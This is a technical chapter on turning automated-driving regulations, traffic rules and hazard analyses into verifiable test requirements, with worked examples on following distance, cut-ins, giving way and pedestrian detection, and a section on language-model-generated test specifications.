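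The link back to the clause has to include the version of the regulation, because the same clause number can refer to different obligations in different versions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists four sets of changes between September 2021 and January 2023. One extended the regulation to goods vehicles, and another raised the speed limit and added lane changes. The regulation also provides for a software identification number, which the manufacturer can store with each test result to show which software produced it.

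### Worked example: the minimum following distance

Clause 5.2.3.3 contains several obligations. The system must keep the minimum distance given by the clause's formula at speeds up to 60 km/h, and restore it after another road user has shortened it. Below 2 metres per second, the formula would allow very small distances, so the clause sets a minimum of 2 metres. Above 60 km/h, the system must follow national traffic law, and test requirements for this duty have to be derived differently.

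For passenger cars, the regulation gives these values:

| Speed (km/h) | Speed (m/s) | Time gap (s) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 5.56 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 8.33 | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 11.11 | 1.4 | 15.6 |
| 50 | 13.89 | 1.5 | 20.8 |
| 60 | 16.67 | 1.6 | 26.7 |

The first obligation applies when the system is active, the vehicle is moving at no more than 60 km/h, and there is another vehicle ahead in the same lane. The quantities to observe are the speed of the ADS vehicle and the distance from its front to the rear of the vehicle ahead. A test requirement for a passenger car might read:

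"When the system is active and the vehicle is moving at up to 60 km/h behind another vehicle in its lane, it must always keep a distance of at least its own speed multiplied by the time gap for that speed, and at least 2 metres. This does not apply while the system is restoring a distance that another road user has shortened."

The words "at every moment" matter because an average would hide violations. A car whose distance varies between 15 and 27 metres at 50 km/h may average about 21 metres, which is above the minimum, although it spends much of its time too close.

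Even a clause this specific leaves small details undecided. At 45 km/h, a tester who interpolates the time gap gets 18.1 metres, while one who interpolates the distance gets 18.2. Measurement error has a larger effect. If the speed reading can be off by 0.5 km/h, a car measured at 50 km/h may be travelling at 50.5 and need 21.1 metres instead of 20.8, so a measured distance of 21.0 metres could be a pass or a fail. The test requirement should specify how accurate the instruments must be and whether a result within the measurement error passes or fails.

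The obvious scenario is following a car at constant speed. In one test case, the lead car drives at 50 km/h on a straight, dry road for a minute, and the expected result is that the automated vehicle stays at least 20.8 metres behind it throughout. The vehicle passes if the smallest recorded distance is 23 metres and fails if it is 19 metres.

A test at constant speed omits the more demanding part of the obligation. If the lead car accelerates from 30 to 60 km/h, the required distance grows from 10.8 to 26.7 metres, so the ADS vehicle must accelerate more slowly than the car ahead. A system that copied the lead car's acceleration would pass at a steady 30 km/h but reach 60 km/h with less than half the required distance. Stop-and-go traffic is another scenario to test, because the 2-metre minimum applies there.

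The obligation to restore the distance needs its own test requirement, and the engineer must supply the figures the clause omits. The clause permits harsh braking only if an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. Elsewhere, the regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking below 5 m/s² cannot avoid. The engineer could therefore treat 5 m/s² as the boundary between ordinary and emergency braking, and set the limit for restoring the distance below it. Passengers would probably find 4.5 m/s² harsh too, so a limit below that would be easier to defend.

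The engineer can base the time limit on how quickly gentle slowing restores the gap. If the ADS vehicle drives 5 km/h slower than the car ahead, the gap grows by 1.4 metres per second, so recovering 9 metres takes between six and seven seconds. A limit of ten seconds would be reasonable in that case, but the record should make clear that the engineer chose it and that it does not come from the regulation.

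### Worked example: the cut-in rule

Under the cut-in rule, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds the closing speed divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. The rule applies only if the slower vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The tester must determine the time to collision at "lane intrusion", the United Nations text's term for the moment when the outside of the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

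At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the threshold is

10 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds

and at that speed 1.18 seconds correspond to a gap of 11.8 metres. The gap grows faster than the closing speed, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed:

| Closing speed | Threshold (s) | Gap at lane intrusion (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 | 3.8 |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 | 11.8 |
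| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 1.60 | 24.0 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 | 40.3 |

Testers need to observe both vehicles' speeds, the gap between them and the position of the intruding tyre. The criterion is that the vehicles do not touch. A test requirement could read: "If a slower vehicle cuts in at constant speed after at least 0.72 seconds of visible sideways movement, and the time to collision at lane intrusion is above the threshold, the gap must stay above zero."

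In one test case, the ADS vehicle travels at 90 km/h and the other car at 54 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The other car starts from the middle of its lane, moves sideways at 1 m/s and is 13 metres ahead at lane intrusion. The time to collision is then 1.3 seconds, which is above the threshold, so the expected result is no contact. The table compares two systems in this test case and adds a third run with a smaller gap. In all three runs, the ADS vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², and for simplicity the brakes reach full force immediately after the delay.

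| Gap and time to collision | Delay before braking | Outcome | Verdict under the cut-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m, 1.3 s | 0.35 s | Gap shrinks to 1.2 m | Pass |
| 13 m, 1.3 s | 0.8 s | Contact at 23 km/h | Fail |
| 10 m, 1.0 s | 0.35 s | Contact at 17 km/h | Rule does not require avoidance |

The first vehicle loses 3.5 metres of the gap before it brakes and 8.3 metres while braking. The second loses 8 metres before it brakes, and the remaining 5 metres are not enough to avoid a collision. The third run also ends in a collision, but the vehicle has not broken the cut-in rule because the time to collision was below the threshold. A tester who recorded only "contact" or "no contact" could not tell the second run from the third.

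The verdict can also depend on when the gap is measured. At 1 metre per second, the tyre takes 0.3 seconds to travel from the lane marking to the reference line, and the gap shrinks by 3 metres in that time. A tester who measures a gap of 14 metres when the tyre crosses the marking calculates a time to collision of 1.4 seconds and expects the vehicle to avoid a collision. At lane intrusion, however, the gap is only 11 metres and the time to collision is 1.1 seconds, so the obligation to avoid a collision does not apply.

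Scenarios near the threshold are the most informative, because a system that handles a gap of 12 metres will usually handle one of 40 metres. The tester still has to choose closing speeds, sideways speeds, weather and types of vehicle, and could vary all of them almost without limit.

### How the UN drafters derived their criteria

The World Forum wanted criteria for every kind of ADS, so it could not write a formula for each manoeuvre. It assigned the requirements to one expert group and the validation methods to another. UNECE records that an early draft from the requirements group had a table with safety recommendations in one column and more detailed provisions in the next. The group planned a third column with criteria for assessing both. For example, a row might list driving safely, then keeping a suitable distance from other road users, then a rule for deciding whether a recorded distance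 was suitable.

The World Forum endorsed the resulting guidelines on "verifiable criteria" in June 2023. The section on interaction with users was still unfinished, and the group's American co-chair presented an updated version in November (GlobalAutoRegs, *Guidelines for Regulatory Requirements and Verifiable Criteria for ADS Safety Validation*, 2023). A verifiable criterion is one that an assessor can check, though it need not be the same number for every vehicle. Checking also requires a method, and in January 2024 the two groups combined their work in one document, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Guidelines and recommendations for ADS safety requirements, assessments and test methods* (2024).

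The 2026 texts extend this idea with an annex on behavioural competencies, which is Annex 5 in the Global Technical Regulation and Annex 7 in UN Regulation No. 185. A behavioural competency is something an ADS must be able to do in a given kind of situation, such as yielding to a pedestrian. In a January 2026 draft listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2026), the annex is titled "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach". As in the EU's procedure, the manufacturer starts from the ODD rather than a clause.

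Suppose the ODD of an automated shuttle on a country road includes animals, which UNECE lists in the annex's first table. The engineer works out what an animal might do there. For example, a deer might stand on the road after a bend. The competency is to detect the deer and slow down or stop. The logical scenario then needs ranges for the shuttle's speed, the sharpness of the bend and the distance at which the deer comes into view. The criterion still has to come from a requirement, such as the duty not to cause collisions.

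In places, the annex itself supplies a figure. According to UNECE, the drafters proposed in May 2026 changing two rows of its fifth table to specify a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" with a deceleration of 4 m/s². Regulation No. 157 uses the same figure as a limit for its minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the system stops the vehicle if the driver does not take over. At 4 m/s², a vehicle needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h. A tester can compare measured braking with such a figure, but could not do so if the text required only a safe stop.

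The annex changed repeatedly during drafting. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025) lists a first proposal in February 2025, a three-day workshop on scenarios in Paris in September, and a revision in December on which Germany commented within a week. An official guidance document for interpreting the two texts is due for consideration and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). It is supposed to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide.

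An explanatory proposal for the UN Regulation, summarised by UNECE, has the assessor choose confirmatory tests based on the particular ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. A manufacturer that derives test requirements only for conditions inside the ODD will therefore be unprepared for a test of whether the shuttle stops when it approaches a flooded road.

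### The earlier NHTSA framework

In an earlier framework for NHTSA, Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) build test scenarios from four components: the manoeuvre the ADS is performing, the elements of the ODD, the response to objects and events, and any system failure. The cut-in, for example, could combine lane keeping, a wet motorway at dusk, braking for a car that moves into the lane, and a front radar that has just failed.

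Because failures are a separate category, an engineer has to consider a cut-in with a failed radar as well as one with everything working. Regulation No. 157 also requires the system to manage failures, but its cut-in rule does not mention them, so someone working from that rule alone could easily forget them. The drawback of the separate category is the number of combinations. Ten manoeuvres, 20 sets of ODD conditions, 15 kinds of event and five failure states give 15,000 combinations before the engineer chooses any speeds.

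The framework organises scenarios but does not derive their pass criteria from a legal clause. There was little reason to do so, because the federal vehicle safety standards contain no clauses on how an ADS must drive. The AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, has tried to supply measures by listing a basic set of behaviours and demonstrating how to derive metrics for them. It describes the results as a "directional indication" of safety performance and a starting point for further assessment, which is a weaker claim than a pass or a fail.

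Starting from the clauses gives a different list from starting from the ODD, and an engineer can use one list to check the other. A scenario from the ODD, such as a mattress falling from a lorry, may match no specific clause. It then has to go under a general requirement, and somebody must define what counts as a pass. If a clause has no matching scenario, either the clause does not apply to this vehicle or the list of scenarios has a gap.

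### How a derivation can go wrong

A derived requirement is incorrect if it differs from the clause it came from, and a unit error is a simple way for this to happen. The cut-in formula needs the closing speed in metres per second. If an engineer enters 36 km/h as 36 instead of 10, the threshold becomes 3.35 seconds, and the requirement then doesn't oblige the vehicle to avoid a collision after any cut-in at less than about 33 metres. The vehicle would pass tests that it should fail, and nothing in the results would look odd. It is therefore worth having a second engineer recalculate the threshold from the clause, which would reveal the error within a minute.

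A set of requirements is incomplete if it omits part of the obligation, and the conditions of the cut-in rule create such a gap. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has to move 1.15 metres sideways before its tyre reaches the reference line. If it moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, it gets there in less than 0.72 seconds and the rule does not apply. The logical cut-in scenario in the first section included sideways speeds of up to 2 metres per second. For the fastest of these cut-ins, and for a car that cuts in and then brakes, the manufacturer must rely instead on the general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions.

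Nobody can prove that a list of scenarios is complete, but a manufacturer can give reasons to believe that little is missing. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* recommends a systematic method for generating scenarios, a rigorous format for recording them, and a review by people with different kinds of experience. Simulations can help the reviewers understand the scenarios correctly. The document also suggests comparing the list with data from vehicles in operation to find missing situations.

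Requirements can contradict one another even when each is faithful to its own clause. Suppose an engineer decides that braking above 4 m/s² is harsh, and applies this limit whenever another car cuts in. In the 13-metre test case, a vehicle that starts to brake after 0.35 seconds has 9.5 metres left to slow by 10 m/s, so it must exceed the limit and brake at about 5.3 m/s² to avoid a collision. The clause on following distance makes an exception for emergency manoeuvres, and the conflict arises because the engineer left that exception out.

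The most troublesome errors concern validity, meaning whether a pass shows that the vehicle has met the clause. Suppose the test requirement for following distance is correct in every detail, but the tester takes the distance from the ADS's own log to save the cost of a separate instrument. If the ADS's radar overstates the distance by 2 metres, then at 50 km/h the ADS keeps a measured distance of 21.5 metres, and the log shows a pass throughout the run. The true distance is only 19.5 metres, however, and the clause requires 20.8, so the vehicle violates the clause for the whole run. Rereading the clause or repeating the test with the same radar would not reveal the error.

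A test can also be invalid, even with perfect instruments, if the vehicle or the setting is unrepresentative. Regulation No. 157 defines the detection range of the sensors as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target, allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. A test on a new car with clean sensors overstates this range. The manufacturer also needs evidence about ageing, or a criterion with enough margin to allow for it.

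### Derivation with language models

A large automotive project has from 500 to more than 5,000 software requirements, and writing test specifications for them often takes weeks, so several groups have tried using language models to write them. *Req2Road* (Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 written requirements for a system that detects children left behind in parked cars. Once the ignition is off, the system has ten seconds to determine whether a child is alone in the car. It then alerts the driver, and if nobody responds, it goes through several stages, including sounding the horn, adjusting the air conditioning and contacting the emergency services.

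The researchers gave GPT-5 the requirements and a flowchart of these stages, and it wrote test scenarios, each divided into a starting situation, an event and an expected result. Other models matched the terms in the scenarios to vehicle signals, such as cabin temperature, and wrote the scripts to run the tests. The scenarios for 32 of the 36 requirements could be run without changes. The other four needed corrections, mostly because their requirements were vague about unusual cases or offered alternatives joined by "or" without listing them all.

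The models were tested under favourable conditions. The researchers had already removed duplicates and inconsistent wording from the requirements, whereas an engineer working directly from Regulation No. 157 starts without that preparation. The researchers also reviewed all the output. They recorded review times of one to five minutes per requirement for the scenarios, one to three minutes per scenario for the signals, and five to 20 minutes per scenario for the code and the checks on its results.

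"Executable" is also a modest standard, since it only requires that the software can read and run a scenario without errors. The researchers ran generated tests in simulation and then in a real car, with a dummy on the back seat that vibrated and played recordings of a crying baby. These runs concentrated on the air conditioning stage, for which the team had built a prototype by hand. The car raised the cabin temperature from 18 to 22 °C, and the scripts needed little more than new connection settings to move from the simulator to the vehicle. But Zyberaj and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the tests would detect faults. A test that checks too little can run without errors and still pass a defective system. They propose planting errors, such as a missing stage or a reversed threshold, and counting how many the tests catch.

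Matching terms to signals was harder than writing the scenarios. Given 16 likely signals, GPT-4o-mini picked the four correct ones and no others. Given the full catalogue of 982, it picked only two of the correct ones and added four wrong ones. Combining requirements was also difficult. For a scenario based on three requirements, GPT-4.1 produced a fully correct script within three attempts, but GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini did not. All three models are now well behind the best available, so current ones may do better at both tasks. However, even a better model cannot determine which alternatives the writer of a vague requirement had in mind.

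The published log of the simulated run shows that automatic links need checking too. Its last step confirms that the system has stopped escalating, but it is labelled with the number of a low-battery requirement, under which escalation must continue. The numbering may have changed between versions. An assessor who followed the link would still reach the wrong requirement.

A language model that processes thousands of requirements one at a time misses how they interact, and one that receives them all at once may exceed its context limit. In *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements*, Ayman, Sedik and colleagues (2026) group requirements by meaning and have a model summarise each group. The model then writes one to five test specifications for each requirement, plus integration tests that must each cover at least two requirements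 from the same group. For an ADS, an integration test might have a car cut in, then check that the vehicles do not collide and that the following distance recovers.

Ayman and colleagues report that their system covers such interactions better than the methods they compared it with. It also produces two tables that link every requirement to its tests, so a requirement without a test would be easy to spot. A filled cell shows only that a link exists, and somebody still has to check that the test examines what is required. If a group and its neighbours contain more than 20 requirements, the model receives only a random sample of 20, which may leave out a relevant one.

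Driving requirements can depend on things that the vehicle can only estimate, a difficulty that the child detection system largely avoids. Zyberaj and colleagues consider their method feasible where a requirement refers to signals that the vehicle can observe and whose names are stable. Cabin temperature is such a signal. The cut-in rule, however, depends on the position of another car's front tyre relative to a lane marking, which the ADS can only estimate with its own perception. A script that takes this position from the vehicle's signals will run without errors, but using those signals repeats the mistake of measuring the following distance with the system's own radar.

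## Clauses that refer to traffic law or to the manufacturer's own hazard analysis

Some clauses contain nothing that a tester could measure. For example, Regulation No. 157 refers to the country's traffic law for the following distance above 60 km/h. Other clauses require the manufacturer to identify and control its system's hazards, so their content depends on an analysis that the manufacturer has yet to carry out. Before an engineer can write test requirements for either kind of clause, someone has to supply the missing content from a highway code or a hazard analysis.

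### Splitting a traffic rule into parts

Legislators wrote traffic rules for people, who can make sense of phrases such as "slow down" or "when it is safe to do so". Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, propose a restricted form of English that makes the parts of a rule explicit. Each rule has a cause, an effect and, where needed, an exception:

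IF (cause), you MUST or MUST NOT (effect), UNLESS (exception).

The cause can be a road condition, a manoeuvre, or another property such as poor visibility. The terms used to describe it come from standard ODD vocabularies, so software can match rules to scenarios. For example, a rule about pedestrian crossings applies to every scenario labelled "pedestrian crossing".

Overtaking needs several such statements. Rule 162 of the UK Highway Code lists what a driver should check beforehand, and Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, restricts overtaking near pedestrian crossings. Together they give these parts:

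| Part | Content | What the tester still has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The ADS vehicle is about to overtake | When overtaking begins |
| Required beforehand | The road ahead is clear, there is a suitable gap in front of the vehicle to be overtaken, and nobody behind has begun to overtake | Distances for "clear" and "suitable" |
| Forbidden | Overtaking a vehicle that is approaching a pedestrian crossing or has stopped just before it | How near counts as "approaching" |
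| Exception | The overtaking vehicle is slow enough to stop immediately for a pedestrian on the crossing | A speed and a stopping distance |

Simple physics gives some of the entries in the right-hand column. Suppose an ADS vehicle at 90 km/h overtakes a lorry at 70 km/h on a road with one lane in each direction. It starts 20 metres behind the lorry and returns to its lane 20 metres ahead of it. Including the lengths of both vehicles, it has to gain about 61 metres on the lorry, which takes 11 seconds. In that time it travels 275 metres, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed. "Clear" therefore means at least 550 metres of empty road, and a two-second margin adds another 100. An ADS that can detect oncoming cars only up to 250 metres ahead would have to stay behind the lorry.

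Irvine and colleagues also distinguish verifiable from unverifiable wording. A tester can verify "distance to junction is greater than 10 m" as written, but needs a definition of "sufficient" before verifying "distance to junction is sufficient". An instruction to "be aware" of something is never verifiable, because nobody can measure awareness.

The researchers rewrote four rules to demonstrate the language, but did not test a vehicle or a simulation against them. Some of the rewritten rules differ in meaning from the originals. Rule 162 uses "should", which marks advice in the Highway Code, but the new version uses "MUST", which marks a legal duty. Rule 236 forbids fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. The new version requires them when fog seriously reduces visibility, and its ban applies only when there is fog but visibility is still good enough. A tester who relied on the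 new version would fail a car that drives through thick fog without fog lights, which Rule 236 permits, and could pass one that switches them on during a clear night, which Rule 236 forbids. Structured wording makes such differences easier to notice, but somebody still has to compare the new rules with the originals.

### Giving way, written as a formula

*Methodology for Specifying and Testing Traffic Rule Compliance for Automated Driving* (Glatzki, 2023), a dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt, turns German traffic rules into logical formulas that software can evaluate on recorded drives. The formulas cover local rules, which depend on signs, markings and the layout of the road. Glatzki found that five attributes of a stretch of lane are enough to describe these rules: the speed limits, the rules for crossing its boundaries, who has priority in it, whether overtaking is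 allowed, and which lights are required. Software can derive these attributes from a detailed map.

Glatzki had to define overtaking before he could formalise a ban on it, because the German regulations do not define it. His formula counts a manoeuvre as overtaking if the whole ADS vehicle was at some point behind the other vehicle and part of it is later ahead of the other vehicle's front. The ADS vehicle breaks the ban if it gets ahead within the restricted stretch, even if it pulled out before the sign, but not if it was already ahead when it reached the sign. Glatzki did not test this formula, because the test drives included no overtaking.

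The rules on giving way took more interpretation because the regulations do not define priority clearly. Glatzki therefore consulted the federal catalogue of traffic offences and the explanations that German police officers receive in training. The catalogue lists separate offences for obstructing, endangering and colliding with a vehicle that has priority. Endangering another vehicle or colliding with it also obstructs it, so a test for obstruction covers all three. A second test checks whether the automated vehicle approached at a moderate speed.

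In one track scenario, a parked car blocked half the lane, and the ADS vehicle had to use the opposite lane, where oncoming traffic has priority. The criterion limits how long it may stay there:

allowed time = arrival time of the oncoming vehicle − safety margin

The arrival time is when the oncoming vehicle is predicted to reach the point where the ADS vehicle returns to its own lane. Because drivers normally cooperate a little, the prediction assumes that a fast oncoming vehicle slows gently, at 1 m/s², but not below 25 km/h. The safety margin was two seconds.

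| | First run | Run after changes to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the oncoming vehicle from the return point when the ADS vehicle left its lane | 88.2 m | 52.6 m |
| Allowed time | 9.32 s | 5.53 s |
| Time taken | 12.48 s | 5.34 s |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

In the first run, the ADS vehicle moved out long before it reached the parked car. Its sensors had not yet detected the oncoming car, and when they did, the vehicle failed to move back. The team changed the planning software to keep the vehicle in its lane for longer. The driver and co-driver agreed with both verdicts.

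Glatzki chose the deceleration, the minimum speed and the margin intuitively, and found that such choices can determine whether a test passes. The second run passed by only 0.19 seconds, so it would have failed with a safety margin of 2.5 seconds. The formula can also give a false violation. If the oncoming driver slows down to park, the ADS vehicle may exceed its allowed time without obstructing anyone.

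The rule on maximum speed needed hardly any interpretation, but the vehicle broke it in almost all the tests, by up to 1.75 km/h. The developers had deliberately made it drive slightly above the 30 km/h limit to avoid frequent gear changes, because it changed between second and third gear at 27 to 29 km/h. A developer might consider this harmless in a prototype, but an assessor would need to know whether the criterion includes a tolerance.

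The dissertation shows that formal criteria can find real defects, but it shows this only for a small set of rules. The software that derives the attributes from a map handled roads with one lane in each direction and no traffic lights or roadworks. Glatzki also points out that tests for a vehicle's release would need independent measuring equipment, whereas these drives used the prototype's own.

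### Appropriate speed

"Appropriate speed" and similar terms let human drivers adapt to the situation, so replacing them with one number would lose much of their meaning. For approaching a junction without priority, Glatzki proposes a curve that depends on the remaining distance:

v = √(2 × D × s)

where s is the distance to the area in which others have priority and D is the hardest braking that still looks calm to other drivers. If D is 2 m/s², the vehicle may approach at 36 km/h when it is 25 metres away, but only at about 22 km/h when it is 9 metres away. At a higher speed, it could still stop in time by braking harder, but drivers with priority might think that it was not going to yield.

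The vehicle may exceed the curve once it has established that it can cross without obstructing anyone. It fails if it exceeds the curve and then drops below it before the junction, because it must have decided too early that it could cross. The formula allows for the situation, but somebody still has to choose D. Glatzki suggests that a standards committee or UNECE agree on such values and that legislators then adopt them.

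A precise definition can still be a bad one. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) discusses a mathematical model of driving that avoids blame for a collision. According to the report, the model implies a speed of only 10 to 15 miles per hour when a child is playing near parked cars, although people drive safely there at 20 to 25. Many careful drivers would fail a test based on the model. But a regulator might reasonably want an ADS to drive more slowly past children than people do. The choice of speed therefore depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and a closer reading of the traffic rules cannot settle that.

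### Conflicts, exceptions and borders

Sometimes a vehicle can obey one rule only by breaking another. If a van has broken down beside a solid centre line, an ADS vehicle that never crosses the line may block the road for an hour. Koopman and colleagues call for a machine-readable "Digital Highway Code" that covers such exceptions, including when a vehicle may cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, when it may mount the pavement, and what it may do if the traffic lights are defective. The code would also include conventions of politeness, such as when to let others merge.

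Explicit exceptions are easy to test, because each becomes another condition in the test requirement. For example, a tester can check that the ADS vehicle passes the van only when the opposite lane is free. But a list of exceptions, like a catalogue of scenarios, covers only situations that someone has thought of.

An alternative is to rank the rules. Glatzki describes rulebooks, a proposal by Censi and colleagues in which each rule has a score for how badly a manoeuvre violates it, and more important rules take precedence. Avoiding a collision would rank above keeping to one side of a solid line. The ranking can help in situations that nobody listed, but it needs careful justification. If the solid line ranks above keeping traffic moving, the vehicle will wait behind the van indefinitely. Glatzki's formulas cannot yet supply the scores, since they determine only whether the vehicle broke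 a rule. He considers them useful even where breaking a rule is the better choice, because the vehicle should still register the violation. A tester could likewise record the violation first and then decide whether it was justified.

Traffic rules also vary between countries. By Glatzki's count, 83 have ratified the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, but they implement it differently. Germany and Austria use similar signs for traffic-calmed areas, and both require walking speed there. In Germany, drivers must not obstruct or endanger pedestrians. Austria extends this protection to cyclists and prohibits most vehicle traffic, so a robotaxi that passes every test for the German sign might break the Austrian rule by entering the area.

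Glatzki would keep the five attributes and change only the step that derives them from signs and markings, so that engineers could reuse the formulas abroad. The method has worked on German roads, but the dissertation includes no test in another country. Koopman and colleagues would tie each certification to one operational design domain (ODD) and one Digital Highway Code, and require further certification if either changes. Their approach is safer when countries differ in ways that the attributes do not capture, but manufacturers would need many more approvals.

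An ADS programmed with every traffic rule can still hit a pedestrian it fails to recognise. The CertiCAV project, described in Connected Places Catapult's *Assuring the safety of connected and autonomous vehicles*, therefore derives requirements for vehicle behaviour from both existing highway rules and safety goals, which come from hazard analysis. It expresses these requirements in measurable indicators.

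### From a hazard to a test

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a vehicle that does not brake for a pedestrian in its path. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by a malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the system works as built but its specification or performance is insufficient (ISO, 2022, introduction).

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development and testing. Failing to detect a pedestrian in a city gets the worst rating for severity and, without a driver to intervene, usually also for control. With the worst rating in both, the hazard is level D if the engineers also give frequency the worst rating, and level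 C if they rate frequency one step lower.

They then write a safety goal for the whole vehicle, such as "The vehicle must not hit a pedestrian because it brakes too late or not at all." The next steps depend on the cause. The table follows two causes for a vehicle that travels at 40 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s²:

| Step | A fault: the camera image freezes | No fault: the software fails to recognise a person in dark clothing at dusk |
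|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Detect the frozen image and start braking within 1.3 seconds | Recognise the person from at least 16 metres away |
| Test scenario | The tester freezes the image just as a dummy appears 25 metres ahead | The vehicle approaches a dark-clothed dummy in light typical of dusk |
| Criterion | The vehicle stops before the dummy | The vehicle stops before the dummy |

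From 40 km/h, the vehicle needs 10.3 metres to brake to a stop. If the pedestrian appears 25 metres away, that leaves 14.7 metres, which the vehicle covers in 1.3 seconds at that speed. If the vehicle has no faults and starts to brake half a second after recognising the pedestrian, it travels 5.6 metres before braking and stops after about 16 metres in total.

Suppose tests show that the software does not recognise such a person until they are 12 metres away. The vehicle would then hit the person at about 24 km/h. No part is faulty, so replacing the camera with an identical one would not help. The manufacturer could improve the sensors or the software, make the vehicle drive more slowly at dusk, or exclude dusk from the ODD.

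Engineers can also study the consequences of poor perception without waiting for the conditions that cause it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* describes how to inject performance insufficiencies into the system's perception. Some are generic and describe only the effect, while others are specific to a sensor technology. In a simulation, a tester might delete a pedestrian from the list of detected objects until the vehicle is 14 metres away, then 12, then 10, to find out how late a detection the vehicle can tolerate. The tester would still need measurements with real sensors to learn how often detections come that late.

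### Three kinds of disturbance

Engineers need a systematic way to identify causes such as dusk and dark clothing. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) provides one by dividing disturbances into perception, traffic and vehicle control, with a separate annex on each. The perception annex runs to about twenty pages, compared with six for traffic and four for vehicle control. The extra length is understandable because cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) work on different physical principles and fail in different conditions.

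A perception disturbance degrades the sensor data. The engineer considers how each sensor works and what could interfere with it, such as low sun shining into a camera or a metal barrier reflecting a radar signal. The cause may lie in the sensor, in the surroundings or in the object being detected, for example when a lorry's trailer is the same colour as the sky.

Traffic disturbances come from the movements of other road users. The engineer finds them by combining road types, manoeuvres of the ADS vehicle and movements of surrounding vehicles. Three road types, two manoeuvres and four movements by another vehicle would give 24 combinations, including a cut-in while the ADS vehicle keeps its lane on a main carriageway. The engineer discards impossible combinations. Each of the others becomes a functional scenario, for which traffic data can supply the parameter ranges.

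A disturbance to vehicle control changes how the vehicle responds to steering or braking. Examples are a gust of wind on a bridge, a wet surface in a bend or a pothole. Even if the ADS perceives everything correctly and makes a good decision, the vehicle does not move as planned.

The engineer also has to consider combinations of disturbances. In the earlier example, the ADS has to recognise the pedestrian from 21 metres away instead of 16 if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s². Rain may also reduce the distance from which the camera can recognise a pedestrian. An ADS could therefore pass a test at dusk and a braking test on a wet surface but still hit a pedestrian on a rainy evening.

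The pedestrian example goes beyond the standard, which covers only motorways and similar roads. The standard also leaves out misuse, the interface with people, and cybersecurity, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. The Japanese car industry uses a similar classification. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0* covers scenarios unique to motorcycles and scenarios in which several vehicles act at once. Ver4.0 also includes checks on how well the traffic scenarios cover cyclists and pedestrians.

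Each category can still have gaps. For example, someone listing perception disturbances may not think of a radar reporting a metal drain cover as an obstacle if they have never seen it happen.

### The gap between intention and specification

Even a thorough hazard analysis starts from an incomplete description of what the vehicle should do. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this the semantic gap, which arises because engineers lack the conditions that normally let them specify a system's intended function completely. They could conceivably write a complete specification for a lift, because it has a fixed number of floors, doors and buttons, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a city street.

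*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A person given this task works out the details along the way, such as how to react to a closed road or an impatient driver behind. A machine given the same task must also make these decisions, but it lacks the human understanding of context that the instruction relied on.

The gap affects even a simple requirement to avoid pedestrians. An engineer might define a pedestrian as an upright person between 0.8 and 2 metres tall and derive a full set of tests from that definition. The definition excludes a child crouching in the road to pick up a ball. The ADS may meet every written requirement, pass every test and still hit the child, although everybody involved intended it to stop. The engineer can add crouching children to the definition, but other cases remain, such as a person lying on the road to repair a car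 or carrying a mattress that hides most of their body.

In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) attribute the uncertainty in safety assurance to the complexity that emerges when highly automated systems use artificial intelligence in an open environment. They consider the problem particularly relevant to the risks that ISO 21448 covers. Machine learning adds to the problem because developers train pedestrian recognition with examples instead of describing what a pedestrian looks like. The training images then serve as part of the specification, and an engineer cannot derive test requirements from images as they would from written clauses.

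Koopman and colleagues see finding missing requirements as a main purpose of testing on public roads. Test drivers look for unusual road signs, local driving habits, damaged markings and people who deliberately provoke the vehicle. Each discovery can lead to a new requirement, a more realistic simulator or additional test cases. The search never ends because roads and behaviour keep changing, and a larger ODD takes longer to search.

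### Why two manufacturers may test differently

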